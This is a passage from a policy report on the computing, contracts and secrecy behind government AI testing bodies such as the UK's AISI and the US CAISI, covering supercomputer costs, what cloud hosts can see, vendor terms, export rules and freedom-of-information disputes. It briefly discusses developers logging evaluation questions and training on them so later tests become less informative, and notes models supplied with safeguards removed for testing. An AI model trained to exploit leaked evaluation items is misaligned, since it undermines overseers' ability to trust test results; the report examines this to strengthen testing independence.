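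| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | £225 million in government funding | Nvidia |
| Dawn, Cambridge | Dell | Part of the £300 million first phase | Intel |
| JUPITER, Jülich | Eviden and ParTec | €273 million contract | Nvidia |
| MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | Atos, now Eviden | €151 million contract | Nvidia |
| Leonardo, Bologna | Atos, now Eviden | €120 million contract | Nvidia |
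| LUMI, Kajaani | HPE | €144.5 million contract | AMD |

The costs are not directly comparable, because the UK funding can include more than the machine itself. Isambard-AI's £225 million comes to about £41,000 per GPU, or 94p per GPU-hour over five years of continuous use, far below the assumed rental price of £3. However, the total may leave out some electricity and staff costs, and at half use the hourly cost doubles to about £1.90.

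Owning a machine ends the dependence on a cloud company, but four of the six machines use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia cannot take back a GPU it has sold or raise the price afterwards, so an owner depends on Nvidia less than a renter depends on a cloud company. The owner still needs software updates, repairs and, after about five years, new chips. By then its researchers may have written a lot of CUDA code, which would make another Nvidia machine the easiest choice.

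The LUMI supercomputer is the best evidence that a public owner can support large-scale AI work without Nvidia. Finnish researchers and the company Silo AI used its AMD chips to train Poro, a language model with 34 billion parameters. However, the owner then depends on AMD, which has since bought Silo AI. AMD and Nvidia are both American, so US export rules apply to either choice.

Britain is also adding suppliers. The government listed AMD as a partner in its national resource in August 2026, according to the change log for *AI Research Resource* (2026). A country with machines from several chip makers can move some work between them if its researchers keep their code portable.

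The government has also looked into renting extra capacity for the resource. Under the market notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, UKRI and the universities of Bristol and Cambridge would keep the user access agreements and the application portal. A cloud company would provide only the computing and its technical support. This is a sensible way to limit lock-in, because the government could replace the cloud company without changing how researchers apply or who selects them.

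### What AISI runs on

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the government's programme for larger supercomputers. That figure is the total value of national programmes that AISI shares with other users. AISI has not published how many hours it uses on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, what percentage of the machine it can claim, or which users it would displace when the machine is busy.

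Other users have large allocations too. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that start-ups backed by a government fund can receive up to 1 million GPU hours each. Isambard-AI can supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year running continuously, so the maximum award is about 2% of its annual capacity. If AISI used 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have about 2.4 million hours. Renting those at £3 an hour would cost about £7.2 million, or 11% of AISI's £66 million annual budget.

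AISI's spending on commercial clouds is just as unclear. The £30,000 Advai order from BEIS is the only notice found that mentions both the institute and computing capacity, and it does not show whether any of the money reached a cloud company.

AISI's parent department has a much larger contract with AWS. Contracts Finder (2025) lists it at £18.1 million from June 2025 to September 2027, or about £7.8 million a year. The description mentions three other digital teams that had recently joined the department, but not AISI. The contract should not be counted as AISI spending, though the notice does not rule out AISI using it. Because a shared-services unit placed the order, a search under AISI's name would not find the contract even if AISI did use it.

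AISI has published an extension for Inspect that creates test environments on AWS virtual machines. Its other extensions support Kubernetes and Proxmox, a system that organisations can run on their own servers. AISI therefore seems able to use more than one kind of infrastructure, but the code does not show where most of its tests run.

There is no documented case of a public AI testing body switching its computing supplier, or trying and failing to do so. Most of these bodies are only a few years old, and many of their first contracts have not yet ended. A body could also decide that moving was too expensive without publishing the calculation.

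The closest example at AISI involves staff rather than computing. On 16 June 2026 its parent department, DSIT, announced that it intended to give Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security support for the institute. It published the award six days later. DSIT (2026) justified the award by the need for "immediate continuity of delivery". Continuity can be a good reason to keep a supplier, especially for security work. A cloud company already running AISI's tests could benefit from the same argument when its contract comes up for renewal.

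## What suppliers, governments and the public can see

A cloud company that hosts a testing body's work for several years learns a good deal about that work without opening any files. To bill the customer, it has to know who the customer is, which machines they rent and for how long. Whether it can also see the tests depends on how the testing body sets up its machines and what the contract allows.

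### What a host can observe

Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. They think a company could use these to estimate how much computing a job took and tell whether the customer was training a large model or running a finished one. Training typically keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from running a model rises and falls with demand. But without access to the customer's code and data, the company could not find out what the training data contained or whether the customer had run a particular evaluation.

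Customers can also give information away. An engineer who asks the cloud company for help with a crashed test may attach logs that contain part of the test, or may mention which model was being tested.

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and as they cross a network. But the chip has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator with enough control over the machine could in principle copy the data from memory at that point. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the memory encrypted with a key that the host's software cannot read. Before the customer sends anything secret, the chip produces a signed report of the software it is running. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's records, a step called attestation.

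| Information | Ordinary rented machine | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and bill | Visible to the host | Visible to the host |
| Type and number of chips, start and finish times | Visible | Visible |
| Amount of network traffic and where it goes | Visible | Visible |
| Stored files | Hidden if only the customer has the key | Hidden if only the customer has the key |
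| Test questions, model weights and answers in memory | Within technical reach | Hidden if the technology works as designed |
| Support requests | Whatever the customer's staff include | Whatever the customer's staff include |

With confidential computing, the tester relies less on the cloud company and more on the chip maker, whose signature certifies the machine. The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to steal keys from Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. A cloud company has that access to its own servers, although a large provider would risk its whole business by trying the attack on a government customer.

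Even the items a cloud company can see could reveal what a tester is doing. If a safety institute that normally rents 64 GPUs rents 500 for ten days, along with thousands of ordinary virtual machines, someone at the cloud company could guess that a large hacking test has begun, perhaps of an open-weight model released that week. That guess might interest a cloud company that owns shares in a competing developer. There is no published case of a supplier using a public tester's records in this way.

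When an institute tests a private model, the developer can usually see more of the test than any outside cloud company can. The questions arrive on the developer's machines as ordinary requests, and the developer could log them unless the testing agreement prevents it. It could then train a later model on them, which would make the next test less informative. Google both develops and hosts Gemini, so an institute cannot rely on a separate host to keep its questions from the developer.

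### What standard contracts allow

A host can technically access more than it has a legal right to use. NVIDIA's published standard agreement for its own cloud service (NVIDIA, 2025) lets the company use customers' files only to provide that service, unless the terms for a particular product allow more. A separate agreement covers the software NVIDIA licenses, including the AI Enterprise suite in the FCA's sandbox. The table compares the clauses that matter most to a tester.

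| Subject | Cloud agreement | Software licence |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Nvidia may collect settings, logs, installed applications and performance data to run and improve the service | Nvidia may collect similar data to improve its products and check that customers follow the licence |
| Benchmarks | Customers need written permission to publish results about the service or Nvidia's GPUs | Customers need written permission to publish results about the software, with exceptions in a separate document |
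| Feedback | Nvidia may use it for any purpose, even if the customer marks it confidential, but may not name the customer | Same |
| Checks on customers | Nvidia may investigate misuse and report it to regulators or the police | Customers must keep records until three years after the agreement ends, and Nvidia may audit them, normally once a year at most |

Neither benchmark clause appears to cover the safety of another company's AI model running on Nvidia's hardware, so an institute could publish that such a model had helped a user write malware. But if the institute found that AMD's chips ran the same tests for half the price, the clause in the cloud agreement would require Nvidia's permission to publish the comparison, and other public bodies might never learn about the cheaper option.

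Cloud customers also need Nvidia's approval to test the security of the service, and further approval to publish their findings. Nvidia's pledge to UK researchers includes work with its agent-security tools. If similar terms apply to that work, the researchers will need a waiver to report flaws freely.

The liability terms favour Nvidia. The cloud agreement sets no cap on what a customer might owe for breaking the benchmark clause. If the company leaks a customer's files, the agreement normally limits Nvidia's liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is more. For a researcher with free computing, the limit would be $100. Nvidia may also suspend or end a free service at any time and for any reason.

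The cloud agreement, read literally, could rule out some safety tests. It bans content that is "deceptive" or "offensive", and a set of prompts for testing a model's safeguards is likely to be both. Nvidia probably did not write the rule with such tests in mind, but a testing body would want an explicit exception.

Governments can negotiate different terms. The software licence has an addendum for US federal agencies, which overrides the licence where the two conflict. Agencies in other countries would have to ask for their own. The terms for the FCA's sandbox are unpublished and may differ from the standard ones.

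AWS has been more open about benchmarks. For several years its standard service terms have let customers publish tests of its services if they include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and accept that AWS may test their products in return. AWS also promises not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. Like Nvidia, it may freely use any suggestions customers make.

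### Early knowledge of government plans

A company that works with officials can also learn what they are planning. The best-documented example is from the United States, where President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits. The public has still not seen the framework, which the White House went through with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026).

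Google and Microsoft took part as developers of models, and there is no evidence that they were included because they supply computing power. What they learned could still help their cloud businesses. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework should set the cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements that apply when the government gets access to a model. A cloud company that knew these requirements before its competitors could start designing a hosting service to meet them sooner.

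Smaller developers have the opposite problem. A second Fortune report (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who would get early access to them.

Consulting companies early also helps, because they can point out requirements that would not work. Microsoft is also open about what it gains from working with government testers. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it promises to apply what it learns to how it designs, tests and deploys its own systems. If it does, its customers get safer products, while its competitors may have to wait for a published report to learn the same lessons.

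### Reports from cloud companies to governments

Governments depend largely on what developers choose to report about training their models, which Heim and colleagues argue may not always be reliable. They propose that cloud companies check their customers, much as airlines check passengers, and report large training runs to the government. The scheme would apply only to jobs costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It would include jobs that companies run in their own data centres, so Google could not avoid it by training Gemini in-house.

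The US government had begun to build part of this system. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

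President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That did not automatically end the proposal, which also drew on a 2021 order. A policy database still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("KYC" stands for "know your customer") as unfinished in March 2025, and no final version is known. California's legislature passed a bill with similar customer checks in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission when they use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model.

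Even a strict reporting rule would tell a government about the developers whose models need testing, but not about who tests them or with whose help. Biden's order set its initial reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, reaching the threshold would take about 70 million GPU-hours, or roughly $210 million at an assumed $3 an hour. At that price, the Alignment Project's AWS credits would buy at most about 2.2 million hours.

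By 2026, US rules on cloud customers were mainly about keeping advanced chips from China. A January rule on chip exports (Federal Register, 2026) made the recipient of the chips responsible for screening out unauthorised remote users. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) said this rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in other countries.

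Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The threshold applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work between two of them.

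To comply, operators need to know who owns their large customers and how much computing those customers use. Some of this could reach the US government through a licence application. But whether the rule applies depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so the government may learn more about a Chinese company renting 800 chips than about an American one training on 100,000.

The rule could also affect public testing in Singapore, one of five countries for which the US has added licence requirements on advanced chips. Users headquartered in the US are exempt as long as the exporter reports the transaction. A Singaporean agency might therefore need a licence to import its own GPUs, while Google would not need one for its data centres there. This gives the agency another reason to rent from an American company, and the reports give the US government a record of that company's chips.

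### The agreements of May 2026

Safety institutes learn about companies mostly through voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX, also rent out computing power.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it did not list them.

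The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its partnership with Microsoft the same month in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, which is only a few sentences long. Besides dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the announcement mentions research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's announcement is more detailed. The company will help test its own models, and will develop shared methods and data sets with CAISI.

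Shared data sets could make testing cheaper and easier to repeat, but a developer that helped write the questions has also seen the answers. CAISI could deal with this by keeping a second set of questions private and checking whether Microsoft's models do noticeably worse on it, but neither announcement says whether CAISI will.

The announcements also do not cover several points that affect how independent the tests are:

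- how long before release a company must provide a model
- whether the company can read, change or delay a report
- whose machines host the tests, and who can read the logs
- whether either side pays the other or supplies computing power
- how either side can end the agreement

They also do not mention records of cloud customers' computing use. Microsoft could therefore give CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed but no information about the developers who rent Azure's chips. Nothing published indicates that any testing partnership provides such records, although the full agreements might.

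### What freedom-of-information law protects

A few agreements are public. The UK government published its 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are short and not legally binding, and the AI Verify Foundation publishes its membership charter. To see the others, outsiders usually have to file a freedom-of-information request.

AISI is part of a government department, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Two exemptions are especially relevant to a supplier's contribution. One protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but a department may rely on it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. The other protects information that a department received in confidence from someone else. It has no such balancing test, although judges consider the public interest when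 deciding whether a duty of confidence exists.

The second exemption is of limited use for hiding a deal. In 2006 a UK tribunal considered Derry City Council's refusal to release its agreement with the airline Ryanair over the use of the council's airport. The tribunal ruled that the council had not obtained the agreement from Ryanair, because the two sides had negotiated it. Release might harm commercial interests, but the tribunal decided that the public interest favoured it. By the same reasoning, a cloud company's technical documents might stay secret while the price and conditions of its deal with AISI became public.

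A supplier's contract cannot cancel a department's duties under the Act, but it can create confusion about what the department may publish. Nvidia's standard cloud agreement allows its own terms and the customer's order form to count as confidential for five years. The clause makes an exception for disclosure ordered by a court or government body but does not mention freedom-of-information requests. A public body that signed the agreement unchanged might hesitate to publish the price, so it would be better to add an exception for the Act before signing.

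US law gives companies more protection. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information qualifies as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if the company can't prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. To withhold the information, an agency must still expect release to harm an interest that the exemption protects. If NIST promised Microsoft privacy in their agreement, it could more easily refuse a later request for what Microsoft provided.

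Requests also take a long time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to answer a simple request. The White House's framework allows up to 30 days of review before a model's release, so an answer that slow would arrive months after customers had started using the model.

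### The unpublished US framework

The secrecy of that framework has become the main test of how much Americans can learn about their government's AI testing. The administration has described it only in general terms. Citing people briefed on the White House meetings, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art". Trump's June order provides for classified benchmarks and a classified threshold for which models qualify, but according to Axios, it does not classify the framework itself.

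The decision not to publish the framework drew criticism from across the political spectrum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". In a September letter reported by Semafor, more than two dozen organisations asked for the framework's release. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets.

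The non-profit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

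On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official letter and index, which cover 60 pages in 30 records:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential government advice |
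| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", which get early access to a model | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. No court is known to have ruled on it.

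The government used the exemption for business secrets only for the messages about trusted partners, not for the framework, because officials had drawn the partners' names from customer lists that companies had given them in confidence. Those lists could plausibly qualify, since a developer would not want its competitors to know its best customers. The names could also help spies or criminals choose a target. But the public cannot tell whether the trusted partners include cloud companies, or companies that own shares in the developer whose model they receive.

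The national security argument is harder to assess for the seven-page framework, which may contain details of classified tests. The government could black out those details, but it says it can't separate out any part for release. However, developers that might decline to take part have read the framework, so its general rules are not secret from the industry it applies to.

### Where the case for secrecy runs out

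Public testers need some secrecy. If AISI published every question in a hacking test, developers could train their models on the answers and criminals could copy the methods. If it revealed a flaw before the developer had fixed it, attackers could exploit the flaw. Developers also supply unreleased models voluntarily. They might stop if their plans became public, and the public would then learn less.

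Those reasons apply much more strongly to some kinds of information in an agreement than to others. The table suggests what a government could publish while keeping the protection it needs.

| Information | Best reason to withhold it | What a government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods | Criminals could copy them, and developers could train on them | Subject and general method |
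| Results for an unreleased model | Attackers could use flaws that the developer has not fixed | Results after release or repair |
| Companies with early access | Spies and criminals could target them | Number and type of companies, including how many sell computing power |
| Price paid or value donated | Other customers could demand the same discount | Total value and how the company calculated it |
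| Computing used | Daily figures could reveal when tests take place | Yearly hours, by supplier |
| Company's right to review or delay results | Weak, unless the clause describes a secret process | The clause itself |
| Length of the agreement and how to end it | Could weaken a side's bargaining position | Start and end dates, and the notice period |

The commercial argument for hiding the total value of a contribution is weak. NSF published the value of several companies' gifts to NAIRR, and Nvidia announced that its UK pledge was worth $250 million. Companies disclose much larger deals when the law requires it, as Anthropic did when its prospectus revealed how many billions it had promised to spend with Amazon and Google. A detailed price list is more sensitive because a customer could use it to negotiate, but a yearly total would not reveal the price of each chip.

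Disclosing that a company has the right to review results might embarrass the company or the institute, but that is not commercial harm, and readers can't properly judge a report without knowing about the right. A clause that lets Microsoft correct factual errors within two weeks would be a reasonable precaution, but one that lets it remove findings would be a reason to trust the result less, even if Microsoft never used it.

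A government might fairly refuse to disclose how much computing a classified programme uses, since even a yearly total could help a foreign intelligence service estimate the programme's size. But a yearly figure for AISI's shared use of Isambard-AI would reveal little about any particular test, because the machine's size and many of its users are already public.
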